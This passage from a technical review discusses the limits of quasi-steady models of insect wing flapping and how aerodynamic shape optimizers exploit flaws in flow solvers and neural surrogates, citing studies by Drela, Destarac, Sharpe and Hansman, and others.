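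The measured coefficient includes the effect of the mature vortex but not the time it takes to form. Gehrke and Mulleners (2020), in *Phenomenology and scaling of optimal flapping wing kinematics*, tracked this growth on a flapping wing in water. Lift peaked after the leading edge had moved about three chords at right angles to the wing's surface, and the vortex reached full strength after about four. By the same measure, the fruit-fly wing in the example moves about 3.6 chords per sweep. The vortex is therefore still growing for most of the sweep, whereas the blade-element formula gives it full strength from the start.

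Two further effects arise during the flip. A wing that pitches up while it is still moving forward gains circulation, and therefore lift, from the rotation. Quasi-steady models can include this, with an added circulation of

$$\Gamma_{\text{rot}} = \pi\left(\tfrac34 - x_0\right)\omega\,c^2$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of pitching and $x_0$ is the position of the pitching axis, from 0 at the front edge to 1 at the back. They can't include the other effect, wake capture, in which the force jumps after a reversal because the wing runs into its own wake. Dickinson and colleagues count wake capture among the three mechanisms behind insect lift, along with rotational circulation and delayed stall, their term for what the leading-edge vortex does during the sweep.

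Blade-element theory also computes the forces on each wing as if it were alone, but the two wings affect each other. Some insects clap their wings together above the back and then fling them apart, and the air that rushes into the widening gap strengthens the circulation around both wings.

Coefficients from a revolving wing already include some downwash, but they may not hold in forward flight. Dickson and Dickinson found in *The effect of advance ratio on the aerodynamics of revolving wings* that the coefficients vary with forward speed and the wing's position in the stroke, and they built a modified quasi-steady model that accounts for both.

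### Which strokes the formulas favour

The lift from sweeping and the aerodynamic power both depend only on the product of the stroke's amplitude and frequency. In the example, a stroke of 20 degrees at about 1,500 beats a second would produce the same lift as one of 140 degrees at 218. In real air, the wing would reverse after moving about half a chord, long before its leading-edge vortex had formed, and would spend all its time in its own wake. Mosquitoes do combine small strokes with high frequencies, and researchers believe that interaction with the wake is particularly important for them. A model that omits the wake therefore can't be used to judge whether such a stroke would work well.

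If the score also penalizes accelerating the wing, optimization instead favors a wide, low-frequency stroke, which needs less acceleration for the same wing speed. If the stroke becomes wide enough, the two wings come together, and the model omits how they interact there.

The timing of the sweep matters as well. Lift depends on the mean square of the wing's speed and power on the mean cube, so for a given lift the cheapest sweep has constant speed. A sinusoidal sweep with peak speed $V$ has a mean square of $V^2/2$. A constant sweep with the same lift moves at $V/\sqrt2$, and the ratio of the powers is

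$$\frac{\tfrac{4}{3\pi}V^3}{\left(V/\sqrt{2}\right)^3}\approx 1.20$$

The sinusoidal sweep therefore needs 20% more power for the same lift. Gehrke and Mulleners describe an optimization by Taha's group that also arrived at a constant sweep speed, with the sweep angle following a triangular wave and the tilt fixed within each pass. Such a wing switches instantly from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other.

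De Boer and Buchner (2026), in *Reversal of a flat plate into its wake*, simulated a very similar reversal. They moved a flat plate face-on through still fluid for one to eight chords, then quickly reversed it, at Reynolds numbers of 100 and 1,000, and compared the drag with a quasi-steady formula. The formula predicted the drag well before the reversal, apart from a small error just after the start. In their worked example, at the higher Reynolds number, the drag after the reversal briefly exceeded four times the predicted value. The formula's coefficients came from the same simulations, so badly chosen coefficients can't explain the gap. The fluid just behind the plate was moving about as fast as the plate, so when the plate reversed, it met this fluid at about twice the speed the formula assumed, and drag grows with the square of speed.

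An insect wing is tilted and flips when it reverses direction, so the factor of four does not apply directly. The 20% saving is still doubtful, because it depends on a reversal and the formula leaves out the extra energy that the reversal takes.

The model of wing flips has a similar problem. Rotational lift is proportional to both the pitching rate and the sweep speed, so an optimizer maximizing lift should flip the wing fast and slightly early, while it is still sweeping. Experiments on the robotic wing support the theoretical coefficient only for fast flips. For a rotation axis a quarter of the way back from the leading edge, theory gives a constant 1.57, but the measured value rose from about 0.4 for slow rotation to 1.55 for the fastest tested. Relative to their wing speed, fruit flies can flip more than 50% faster than that, and an optimizer with no limit on flip speed could go faster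 still.

### Optimized strokes and their checks

Berman and Wang (2007), in *Energy-minimizing kinematics in hovering insect flight*, searched for the wing strokes that let a fruit fly, a bumblebee and a hawkmoth hover with the least power. The three insects' masses span about three orders of magnitude. Berman and Wang described each stroke with eleven numbers and searched for the best values by combining a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, with a gradient-based optimizer. The average lift had to match the insect's weight.

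The resulting wings sweep sinusoidally and hold their tilt constant within each pass. They flip quickly at the ends of the stroke, where aerodynamic forces help turn them over and save the insect some effort. The sweep is not triangular, probably because the model includes the wing's own inertia, which makes sudden reversals take a lot of energy. No similar penalty applied to the flip, so the search could make it arbitrarily abrupt.

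Berman and Wang's model agreed to within about 15% with earlier flow simulations of the same kinds of insect, which is respectable for a model that runs in a fraction of a second. But those simulations predate the optimized strokes by four years, so they could not have included them. An average error of 15% on natural strokes is also a poor guide to the error on a stroke that an optimizer picked from millions because its calculated power was low.

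In *A multi-fidelity modelling approach for evaluation and optimization of wing stroke aerodynamics*, Zheng, Hedrick and Mittal (2013) modelled a hovering hawkmoth with a blade-element model and a Navier–Stokes solver that they had validated against experiments. They calibrated the blade-element model with data from the solver, used it to explore a large range of strokes, and then checked the best one by running it in the solver.

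Over 22 strokes, the correlation between the blade-element model and the solver was 0.91 for mean power but only 0.79 for mean lift. Differences in the blade-element lift accounted for about 62% of the variation in the solver's lift, which is good enough to discard the worst strokes but a weak basis for choosing between the best ones. For the optimized stroke, the blade-element model predicted the general course of the forces correctly but substantially overestimated both lift and power. The search maximized lift per unit of power, so the two errors partly cancelled.

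The main conclusion seems to have survived the check. Zheng and colleagues found it relatively easy to construct a stroke that outperforms the hawkmoth's own, even within the animal's natural amplitude and frequency. The constructed stroke may do better without exploiting errors in the model, because a hawkmoth also has to manoeuvre, cope with gusts and fly forward, and its muscles can't produce every motion that a formula allows.

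A fast, approximate model can also do the first part of a search before a flow solver does the rest. Gehrke and Mulleners describe a study by Lee and Lua that used a quasi-steady model to narrow down the flips of a hawkmoth's wing, then continued the optimization in a flow solver. The search can still miss the best region if the quasi-steady model discards it first.

### Searching on a physical wing

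Gehrke and Mulleners avoided the force model almost entirely by evolving the motion of a mechanical wing. The wing was a rectangular plate, 107 millimetres long with a 34-millimetre chord, in an eight-sided tank of water. It swept through 180 degrees once every two seconds, at a Reynolds number of about 4,900, similar to that of a hawkmoth or a hummingbird. The sweep stayed fixed, and seven numbers set how the wing pitched during it.

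A genetic algorithm evolved a population of 100 candidate motions over 40 generations. The machine performed each motion for eight beats, and a sensor at the wing's root recorded the forces over the last four, when the wake had settled into a repeating pattern. The 4,000 trials took three days, or about a minute each, a speed few three-dimensional flow solvers could match at this Reynolds number.

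The algorithm had two goals, high lift and high efficiency (the ratio of the lift coefficient to the power coefficient), and it produced a range of compromises between them:

| | Highest lift | Highest efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lift coefficient | 2.09 | 1.20 |
| Efficiency | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Angle of attack in mid-stroke | about 45–50° | about 21° |
| Flip | abrupt | gradual |
| Leading-edge vortex | grows fast and lifts off the wing | stays close to the wing |

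Giving up 43% of the lift raised efficiency by 93%. In all the best motions, the wing began to flip before the end of the sweep. The angles also agree fairly well with the blade-element table, where lift peaks near 45 degrees and hovering takes the least power near 25, even though that table comes from a different wing at a much lower Reynolds number. Quasi-steady theory seems to be a decent guide to the tilt of the wing in mid-stroke, but it is least reliable for the timing and speed of the flip.

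Part of the score relied on a model because the sensor could not measure the torque that drives the sweep. Gehrke and Mulleners calculated this torque from the measured drag, assuming that the drag coefficient is the same along the whole wing. A motion that shifted the load toward the tip would need more torque than this formula gives, so it would look more efficient than it was. Nothing suggests that the search found such a motion, and the lift measurements don't depend on the assumption.

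They also found a rule that makes a useful plausibility check. Let $u$ be the root-mean-square speed at which the leading edge cuts through the water at right angles to the wing's surface, and $U$ the average speed of the sweep, both taken at the same representative point along the wing. For all the best motions,

$$\overline{C}_L \approx 2.74\,\frac{u}{U}, \qquad \overline{C}_P \approx 4.90\,\frac{u^2}{U^2}$$

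Other motions produced less lift and required more power for the same $u$. A simulation of this wing that beats both values has probably left something out. Gehrke and Mulleners expect the constants to change with the wing's shape and the Reynolds number, so anyone using a different wing would have to measure them again.

### Repairing the quasi-steady model

The most direct repair is to fit the whole quasi-steady model to a flow solver. At each instant the force is a weighted sum of nine quantities that depend only on the wing's velocity, acceleration and orientation:

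$$\mathbf F(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} I_i\,\mathbf k_i(t)$$

The weights $I_i$ combine air density, wing shape and force coefficients. A conventional blade-element model calculates them strip by strip. The fitted version uses least squares to find the weights that best match the solver's forces. One simulated wingbeat provides a thousand instants to fit.

For a hovering hawkmoth, the conventional quasi-steady model's mean lift differs from the solver's by about 10% and its mean power by about 9%, averaged over a set of varied strokes. Fitting the model's weights to a single stroke reduces the errors for that stroke to around 1 or 2%. The lift error is largest when the wing flips late. The wing then starts its sweep at too steep an angle, the leading-edge vortex breaks away early, and the peak force drops by 60%, which no set of constant weights can reproduce.

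When an optimizer used the fitted model to find the hawkmoth stroke that needs the least power, it chose one outside the range of the 29 strokes available for fitting. The flow solver showed that the model had underestimated this stroke's lift by 6.8% and its power by 12.6%, so the stroke needed about 7% more power per unit of lift than the optimizer had calculated. Many engineers would accept such a small exploit. But the error in power was several times larger than the errors for strokes in the fitting set, because the model had no data near the chosen stroke. The obvious next step would be to add this stroke to the fitting data and search again.

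Better coefficients still leave the model without a memory. De Boer and Buchner's plate points to a way of adding a small one. After the reversal, the extra drag faded more slowly the further the plate had travelled beforehand. When they divided time by the square root of that distance, the curves for different distances nearly coincided in their later part. The reason lies in the ring-shaped vortex that the plate leaves behind. Even a single two-dimensional vortex of strength $\Gamma$ gives roughly the right behaviour. At a point on the plate's path, it pushes the fluid along at

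$$v=\frac{\Gamma\,\Delta y}{2\pi\,(\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2)}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance to the vortex along the path and $\Delta y$ the distance sideways. A quasi-steady program could keep track of the distance covered since the last reversal and add a fading force based on it, at almost no computing cost.

Such a correction would penalize the triangular sweep, the case where the correction is needed in a search. So far it covers only drag, because a plate moving face-on has no lift. De Boer and Buchner note that in other experiments and simulations with tilted wings, the wake raised or lowered the lift depending on when and how the wing pitched.

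### A simulated fruit fly that learned to fly

A simulated fruit fly has learned to fly convincingly without any of these repairs. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built the fly's body from microscope images, with 67 rigid parts and 102 degrees of freedom in the joints. The forces on its wings come from MuJoCo's stateless ellipsoid model, which the team developed for this project.

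They set the force coefficients by making the wings repeat the recorded beat of a real hovering fly and adjusting the values until the lift roughly balanced the body's weight. The resulting drag coefficients were twice MuJoCo's defaults, and the main lift coefficient was 1.7 instead of 1.0. MuJoCo's formula then gives a thin wing a lift coefficient of $1.7\sin 2\alpha$, which is 1.7 at 45 degrees and 1.3 at 25, close to the robotic wing's 1.8 and 1.36.

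The controller combines a pattern generator, which replays the recorded wingbeat, with a neural network that adds corrections. Training rewarded the network for making the body follow the paths and orientations of real flies in 216 recorded or mirrored flights. On 56 flights kept back for testing, the median error was 0.25 millimetres in position, less than a tenth of the body's length, and under 5 degrees in orientation. Like real flies, the model turned by moving its left and right wings slightly differently.

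Vaxenburg and colleagues also changed the lift and drag coefficients by up to 20%, retraining the controller each time, and it still flew well. This is strong evidence that studying how a fly steers doesn't require a flow solver, or even very precise coefficients. A controller that senses its own motion can compensate for moderately wrong forces. But because they retrained the controller after each change, they didn't test whether a controller trained with one set of forces would fly with another, as a controller moved from a simulation to a real robot would have to.

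It also provides little evidence about free optimization, because the fly's training kept the search close to natural flight. The target paths came from real flies. The reward didn't score the wing angles, but the training penalized large corrections to the recorded beat, and the frequency had to stay within a 10% band around 218 beats a second. The coefficients had been tuned on that same beat. They account for the average effect of the vortices, the wake and wing bending in a normal fruit-fly stroke, and there's no reason to expect them to do so for a very different one.

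Drag is a particular concern because balancing the weight does little to constrain it. In a roughly horizontal stroke, drag points mostly sideways and reverses with the wing. By MuJoCo's published formula, the tuned drag coefficient of a very thin wing is about 2.0 at almost any angle of attack. The robotic wing's coefficient is 1.7 at 45 degrees but only 0.75 at 25. Path-following wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, since a simulated motor can push harder.

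A search for the cheapest way to hover would run straight into it. With the tuned formula, hovering at 25 degrees takes 49% more power than at 45. With the measured coefficients, it takes 33% less. The search would therefore settle on 45 degrees, while the most efficient motion of Gehrke and Mulleners's physical wing went down to about 21. (These percentages follow from the formulas; Vaxenburg and colleagues did not optimize for power.)

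This would be a wrong answer but not an exploit, because the model overstates the energy needed at both angles and the chosen stroke would perform better in air than its score suggests. Removing the limits on the wingbeat could allow an exploit, because the same model would then predict full lift for a wing that flaps through 20 degrees 1,500 times a second.

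## Optimizing airfoils against an imperfect flow solver

An airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, is easier to simulate in steady cruise than in flapping flight. In cruise it moves through air it has not yet disturbed, so it is practical to compute the flow around it instead of looking up force coefficients. Automatic searches have nevertheless produced many airfoils that score very well in simulation but would perform worse in flight. In some cases the solver was right, but the designer tested too narrow a range of conditions. In others, the equations or the grid allowed a false solution, or two solutions for the same shape. More recently, searches have moved toward shapes for which a learned surrogate of the solver gives wrong predictions. Any of these faults can produce an odd shape with low computed drag, but they need different remedies.

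### How shape optimization works

The designer first describes the shape by a list of numbers. They may set the heights of small waves added to an existing airfoil, or the positions of control points that bend its surface. Most airfoil studies use between 15 and 100 numbers, and a longer list allows finer detail. The optimizer then solves a problem of the form

$$\min_x\; J(u,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(u,x)=0,\quad g(u,x)\le 0$$

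where $x$ is the list of shape numbers, $u$ is the flow in every cell of the grid and $J$ is usually the drag. The condition $R=0$ means that the flow satisfies the solver's equations. The constraints $g$ cover everything else the wing needs, such as enough thickness for a spar.

A gradient-based optimizer could measure the effect of each number on the drag by changing the numbers one at a time, but that would take an extra flow calculation for each. The adjoint method gets all the effects from a single extra calculation. It solves one linear system for a vector $\lambda$ and uses it for every shape number:

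$$\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial u}\right)^{T}\!\lambda=\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial u}\right)^{T},\qquad \frac{dJ}{dx}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}-\lambda^{T}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}$$

In theory, computing the gradient with an adjoint solver takes about as much computation as computing the flow once. But Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025) report in *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* that their adjoint solver tended to take much longer than the flow solver and sometimes failed. They found that when fewer than 50 numbers described the shape, methods that need no gradient could compete.

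### A bump for every design point

Drela, an airfoil expert, designed the airfoil of the human-powered aircraft *Daedalus* by hand in 1987. About a decade later, he tried to improve it by computer. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes the attempt, which used a solver that couples an inviscid outer flow to a calculation of the boundary layer. With only the lift fixed, the optimizer produced an airfoil too thin to build. Drela therefore also fixed the thickness at the two spars, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment, which is the wing's tendency to tip its nose up or down.

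Drela reports that the optimized airfoil had 13% less drag than the original at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The paper gives the drag coefficients as 0.0994 and 0.0836, but its graph runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100, so the decimal point is one place off. The corrected values, 0.00994 and 0.00836, give a 16% reduction, so a digit or the percentage is probably also wrong.

The improvement came from a bump that the optimizer added to the surface. At the *Daedalus*'s low speed, the boundary layer over the front of the wing is laminar, meaning it flows in smooth layers. Further back it lifts off the surface, turns turbulent and reattaches, enclosing a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. The mixing during reattachment adds drag. The bump filled the space where the bubble would have been, so the flow could reattach with little mixing.

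When the lift changes, the bubble moves and no longer lines up with the bump. At lower lift, the flow separates from the bump and forms a larger bubble than a smooth airfoil would have. At higher lift, the boundary layer turns turbulent ahead of the bump, friction rises quickly, and the wing soon stalls. As Drela gave the optimizer more shape parameters, the range of lift over which the new airfoil beat the old one shrank to almost nothing.

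Drela then included more lift coefficients in the score, giving the higher ones more weight:

| Lift coefficients in the score | Bumps | Performance across the operating range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | Better than the original only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 2 | Still worse than the original in practice, but less so |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, with small drag penalties between the six values |

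A more accurate solver would not necessarily have removed the bumps. The solver predicted the drag penalties on either side of each design point as soon as Drela asked for them, so the low score didn't depend on a simulation error and the bump is not an exploit. Drela blames the formulation of the problem, and says that the optimizer gave the correct answer to the question it received. (The paper reports no wind-tunnel test of the bumpy airfoils, so the size of the benefit at the design points is itself a prediction.)

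The same thing happened at Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound, where the air over a typical airliner wing accelerates to supersonic speed and then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. Drela optimized the RAE 2822, a standard test airfoil, with its thickness fixed at one point. The drag fell by 40%, but the airfoil became too thin elsewhere to hold the box that carries the wing's bending load. When Drela instead limited how much that box would stretch under load, the drag coefficient fell from 0.0178 to 0.0112, a 37% reduction, and the shock disappeared.

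Most of that gain also disappeared away from Mach 0.74. The new airfoil had considerably more drag than the original at lower Mach numbers, and a strong shock returned at higher ones. Optimizing the airfoil at two Mach numbers gave it two bumps, one at the foot of each shock. Using four Mach numbers, from 0.68 to 0.76, still left a significant bump at each of the four shock positions, but these were much less severe than the bumps on the *Daedalus* airfoil. Drela judged the airfoil optimized at four Mach numbers an attractive improvement on the original, apart from its hollow underside, thin trailing edge and stronger nose-down pitching moment.

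### More design points and better constraints

Drela's main remedy is to add operating points in proportion to the number of shape parameters. More parameters let the optimizer work on smaller features of the flow, and more closely spaced operating points stop it from fitting those features one by one. With enough points, the bumps should blend into a smooth surface. Each added point increases the computation, because it needs its own flow calculation at every step.

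A cheaper remedy is to limit how much the surface can curve. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, which describes a neural network that predicts airfoil forces, define the "wiggliness" of an airfoil with lower surface $y_l$ and upper surface $y_u$ as

$$w=\int_0^1\left[\left(\frac{d^2y_l}{dx^2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d^2y_u}{dx^2}\right)^2\right]dx$$

They suggest keeping it below four times the starting airfoil's value. Drela warns that limits on the shape can also rule out the best design, and that the right limit is rarely obvious in advance.

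Some dangers need a constraint of their own because drag hardly reflects them. One is buffet, a shaking of the aircraft that begins when the flow separates behind a shock and the shock starts to move back and forth. Aviation rules require an airliner to be able to carry 30% more lift than in cruise before buffet begins. Simulating the shaking takes far too long for an optimization. Kenway and Martins, in *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, therefore measure how much of the wing has separated flow in a steady calculation:

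$$S_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{S_{\text{ref}}}\int_S\frac{dS}{1+e^{2k(\cos\theta+\lambda)}}$$

$S_{\text{ref}}$ is the aircraft's reference area and $\theta$ is the angle between the air's direction at the surface and the oncoming flow. The fraction is close to one where the air flows backward, making $\cos\theta$ negative, and close to zero where it flows forward. The constants $k$ and $\lambda$ set where this change happens and make it gradual, so that the optimizer can calculate a gradient.

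Kenway and Martins tested the constraint on a model of an airliner with a wing, body and tail. Without it, the optimized wings were vulnerable to buffet even when the score covered several flight conditions. Adding the constraint moved the onset of buffet far enough away to make the designs acceptable. Including drag at the buffet condition in the score would work less well, because the optimizer could offset that drag with lower drag in cruise and still violate the buffet requirement.

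### One airfoil with two drag values

In 2013, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics launched a discussion group to compare optimization methods on shared problems. One problem starts from the NACA 0012, a symmetrical airfoil, in inviscid flow at Mach 0.85 and zero angle of attack. The optimizer has to reduce the drag without making the airfoil thinner anywhere. Because the flow has no viscosity and the airfoil produces no lift, all the drag comes from shock waves or numerical error. The starting airfoil has a drag of 471 counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

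In *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Destarac, Carrier and colleagues (2018) recalculated the drag of seven airfoils submitted by six groups, using one solver and the same three grid sizes for all of them. They found about 90 drag counts for airfoil 2, from McGill University, on the finer grids, although its designers had found about 40 with several solvers.

The airfoil had two steady flows at the same Mach number. In the low-drag flow, the supersonic air forms a single region on each side of the airfoil. In the high-drag flow, each region splits in two, and each part ends in its own shock. The solver reached one flow or the other depending on how the calculation had started.

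Destarac and colleagues confirmed this by changing the Mach number in steps of 0.0001 and starting each calculation from the previous flow. As they lowered it from 0.8505, six of the seven airfoils jumped to the high-drag flow just below 0.85. On the finest grid, they both lowered and raised the Mach number for three airfoils. Airfoils 2 and 7 showed hysteresis, jumping back at a higher Mach number than that of the first jump. Both flows are possible between the two jumps, a range that includes the benchmark's Mach number of 0.85.

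For the final comparison, they started every calculation at Mach 0.8505 and lowered it to 0.85 in two steps, so that any airfoil with two flows would settle into the low-drag one:

| Airfoil | Group | Drag counts, 256 × 256 grid | Drag counts, 1,024 × 1,024 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shape | | 473.3 | 471.2 |
| 1 | ONERA | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| 2 | McGill University | 69.0 | 31.8 |
| 3 | University of Toronto | 54.0 | 42.4 |
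| 4 | University of Bristol | 106.3 | 86.1 |
| 5 | Boeing | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| 6 | NASA and Stanford | 84.9 | 44.7 |
| 7 | ONERA | 52.3 | 27.9 |

The best airfoil, airfoil 7, has only 6% of the original drag, but it lost its low-drag flow when Destarac and colleagues lowered the Mach number to about 0.8494, a drop in speed of less than 0.2 metres per second at cruising altitude. Boeing's airfoil is the only one without such a jump between flows, and it has three times as much drag as airfoil 7. Destarac and colleagues see a strong link between very low drag at a single design point and the existence of two flows.

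The table also shows why a grid check on the starting shape alone isn't enough. Moving from the coarsest grid to the finest changes the original airfoil's computed drag by 0.4% but nearly halves that of airfoil 7. The optimized airfoils have blunt noses, where the pressure changes so sharply that a coarse grid adds false drag. Airfoil 3 also ranks above airfoil 2 on the coarsest grid but below it on the finest.

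An optimization run can stay on the low-drag flow solution from start to finish without anyone noticing. In *Robust aerodynamic shape optimization*, He, Li and colleagues (2019) optimized the same airfoil with 50 shape variables. To save time, their solver started each calculation from the flow around the previous shape, which is normal practice. The drag fell to 7.6 counts, lower than any published result they list for comparison. When they restarted the solver from a uniform flow, the optimized airfoil had a drag of about 72 counts.

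It is hard to say whether the drag figure of 7.6 counts is an exploit. The two flows seem to come from the equations and not just from a programming error, since a second, unrelated solver showed similar behaviour for one of the seven airfoils. An experiment can't settle which flow would occur at these conditions, because real air has viscosity and the equations omit it. Destarac and colleagues report that other researchers have found multiple flows in viscous simulations of related airfoils, but He and colleagues saw no sign of them when they optimized the RAE 2822 in viscous flow. Either way, a wing designer can't safely assume that the lower drag figure will be the one that occurs.

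A designer can check for this fairly easily by restarting the solver from uniform flow, then sweeping the Mach number up and down past the design point on a fine grid. If the drag jumps, the score should include the neighbouring Mach numbers or use the higher of the two drag values. Plaban and colleagues were still using this inviscid airfoil to compare optimizers in 2025, so the problem remains current.

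### False minima on a coarse grid

A grid can also create a minimum that the exact equations don't have. Burkardt, Gunzburger and Peterson showed this in *Insensitive functionals, inconsistent gradients, spurious minima, and regularized functionals*, using a problem whose answer they knew. A slow, viscous flow passes through a channel with a bump on its lower wall. One parameter sets the inflow, and three set the shape of the bump. They calculated the flow past a smooth bump and recorded the velocity along a vertical line just behind it. Then they used an optimizer to try to recover the four parameters from that record, starting from zero.

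The optimizer matched the velocities closely and stopped at a point where the gradient was practically zero. It had found the inflow but not the bump, and refining the grid made matters worse:

| Grid spacing | Three numbers for the bump (correct: 0.375, 0.500, 0.375) |
|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.141, 0.539, 0.060 |
| 0.167 | −1.461, 0.360, −0.084 |
| 0.125 | −1.913, 0.298, −0.291 |

If the minimum were real, the results should have settled down as the grid got finer. Instead, the bump kept getting wavier, so Burkardt and colleagues concluded that the grid had created the minimum. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, because even the coarsest grid was fine enough to calculate the flow accurately.

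This false minimum differs from an exploit because the correct bump scores better. It traps a search that passes nearby, but doesn't offer a higher reward than the right answer. Burkardt and colleagues removed it by adding a penalty for steep slopes to the mismatch $J$ that the optimizer minimizes:

$$J_\varepsilon=J+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\int\left(\frac{dy}{dx}\right)^2dx$$

Here $y(x)$ is the height of the bump. The penalty shifts the true minimum slightly, so they first ran the optimizer with it, then removed it and continued from the result. This gave 0.3735, 0.5001 and 0.3747, almost exactly the right bump. They recommend this over refining the grid until the optimizer escapes, which may take a much finer grid than the flow calculation needs.

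They also found that an inaccurate gradient can stop a search where there is no minimum. When they derived the gradient from the exact equations and then put it on the grid, it did not match the calculated score and in places pointed uphill. He and colleagues had a similar problem with the RAE 2822 airfoil. Their optimizer stopped too early when they simplified the adjoint calculation by ignoring how turbulence responds to a change of shape. Another of their runs failed because it used 160 shape variables, whose control points were too close together for the grid. They recommend spacing control points at least four times as far apart as the surface grid points.

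### When a neural network replaces the solver

Learned surrogates are appealing because they are fast. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design problems, reports that a delta wing takes about 450 processor-hours with a full flow solver and a tenth of a second on a graphics processor with a surrogate. However, the surrogate has learned from a limited set of shapes, and an optimizer can easily produce shapes outside that set.

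Sharpe and Hansman's NeuralFoil imitates XFoil, a fast and widely used airfoil solver. To train it, they ran XFoil on 7.9 million combinations of airfoils and flow conditions. Each airfoil was a random blend of three from a library of 2,174, with further random changes. XFoil converged on a solution for 56% of the cases, and Sharpe and Hansman used the failures too, to train an extra output called analysis confidence:

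$$c=\sigma\!\left(\ell(z)-(z-\mu)^{T}S^{-1}(z-\mu)\right)$$

Here $z$ is a vector that describes the airfoil and flow conditions. $\ell(z)$ is the network's estimate of whether XFoil would converge, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The remaining term measures how far $z$ is from the training data, which have mean $\mu$ and spread described by the matrix $S$. Because this term grows without limit, confidence always falls to zero far from the data.

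Sharpe and Hansman call design optimization an adversarial process because it exploits the model's errors as well as the physics. They tested NeuralFoil on a slightly modified version of Drela's six-point *Daedalus* problem. The optimization took about seven seconds on a laptop. In XFoil, the resulting airfoil performed about as well as both Drela's original and one optimized directly with XFoil. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because it used six design points and NeuralFoil describes an airfoil with only 18 numbers, probably too few to form six narrow bumps.

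Two later studies show what happens in less favourable conditions. Fazliani and colleagues compared NeuralFoil with XFoil on shapes from several optimizers. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, optimized the wing of a small glider together with its controls, with and without a lower limit on confidence. The table gives NeuralFoil's errors relative to XFoil:

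| Shapes tested | Quantity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases with standard airfoils | Drag, average | 0.37% |
| Random test set, including stalled wings | Drag, average | 2.0% |
| Best shapes for several flight conditions | Drag, largest error | 2.67% |
| Best shape for lift-to-drag ratio in one condition | Lift-to-drag ratio | about 9% |
| Other shapes tried in that search | Lift-to-drag ratio | up to about 18% |
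| Glider wing with a confidence limit | Median model error | 3.5% |
| Glider wing without one | Median where XFoil converged | 13% |

Optimizing for several conditions barely increased the error, while optimizing for one increased it several times over. Part of that increase comes simply from dividing lift by drag, which amplifies small errors in either. Fazliani and colleagues also note that the single-condition designs lay at the edge of NeuralFoil's region of confidence.

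The glider result, where the goal was to land in as short a distance as possible, is a much clearer exploit. The optimizer predicted a landing objective of 160 without a confidence limit and 192 with one (lower is better). But the wing designed without the limit had a thickness of 33% of its chord, and its upper and lower surfaces crossed. NeuralFoil's confidence had fallen almost to zero, and XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path. There is therefore almost no evidence for the 17% improvement outside the surrogate.

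Affinita and colleagues required NeuralFoil's confidence to be at least 0.6, but only near the speeds and angles that the glider reached. Requiring it everywhere would have rejected good wings because of low confidence in conditions that never occur in flight. The confidence score mostly measures whether XFoil would converge and whether the shape resembles the training data, and the limit works well for that. But XFoil can converge on a flow that differs from the real one, and no limit on NeuralFoil's confidence would catch that error.

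### Keeping the search near familiar shapes

Cars have more complicated shapes than airfoils, and far fewer simulations are available for training. In ShapeBench's car problem, every optimizer produced a car with very low predicted drag and an unrealistic drooping rear. The benchmark's automatic diagnosis, which combines fixed checks with a language model, flagged these cars as likely cases of surrogate exploitation. Their true drag is unknown because ShapeBench has no full flow solver for cars.

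*Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) checked its surrogate's drag predictions in OpenFOAM, a full flow solver. The paper tested its own method, which steers the search back toward shapes that resemble real cars, and three others on 20 cars each. Each search stopped when the surrogate predicted 30% less drag, but in OpenFOAM the methods' average reductions were between 14% and 21%.

Some of that gap was expected, because the surrogate predicts only pressure drag, while OpenFOAM also includes skin friction. If friction stayed the same, it would have to make up about 42% of the original drag to explain the 17% reduction from the study's own method. Friction makes up far less of the drag on most cars, so the surrogate probably overstated the reduction in pressure drag too.

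Two of the methods that strayed further from realistic shapes reduced the true drag slightly more, by 19% and 21%, but according to the study their cars were no longer valid shapes. Staying close to real cars helps produce a shape that can be built, but these results are not evidence that it makes the drag prediction more accurate.

Generative models can also supply better training data. *DiffGeo*, the method in *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), learns to generate new shapes much as image generators produce pictures. Starting from only 50 unrelated shapes, the researchers generated training sets for surrogates and used the surrogates to maximize the lift-to-drag ratio. They compared predicted and simulated values for the shapes that the optimizer passed through, which is a much more relevant test than accuracy on random shapes. Four surrogates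 led to distinctly different results, and those trained on shapes that *DiffGeo* had generated to meet the design requirements led to better designs than those trained on random variations.

If the search has to cover unfamiliar shapes, a designer can extend the training data. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) tested a surrogate on a family of sedans that was missing from its training data. Its average error was about 15%, twice the drag reduction that the optimization eventually achieved. Its $R^2$ score was −18.42, which is far worse than predicting the same average drag for every car. (A perfect prediction scores 1 and that average scores 0.)

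The researchers then adapted the surrogate to the new family and optimized one of its cars. They confirmed with a full flow solver that the drag coefficient had fallen by 7.4%, from 0.2745 to 0.2541. The surrogate had predicted 0.2599 for the final shape, overestimating the drag by 2.3%.

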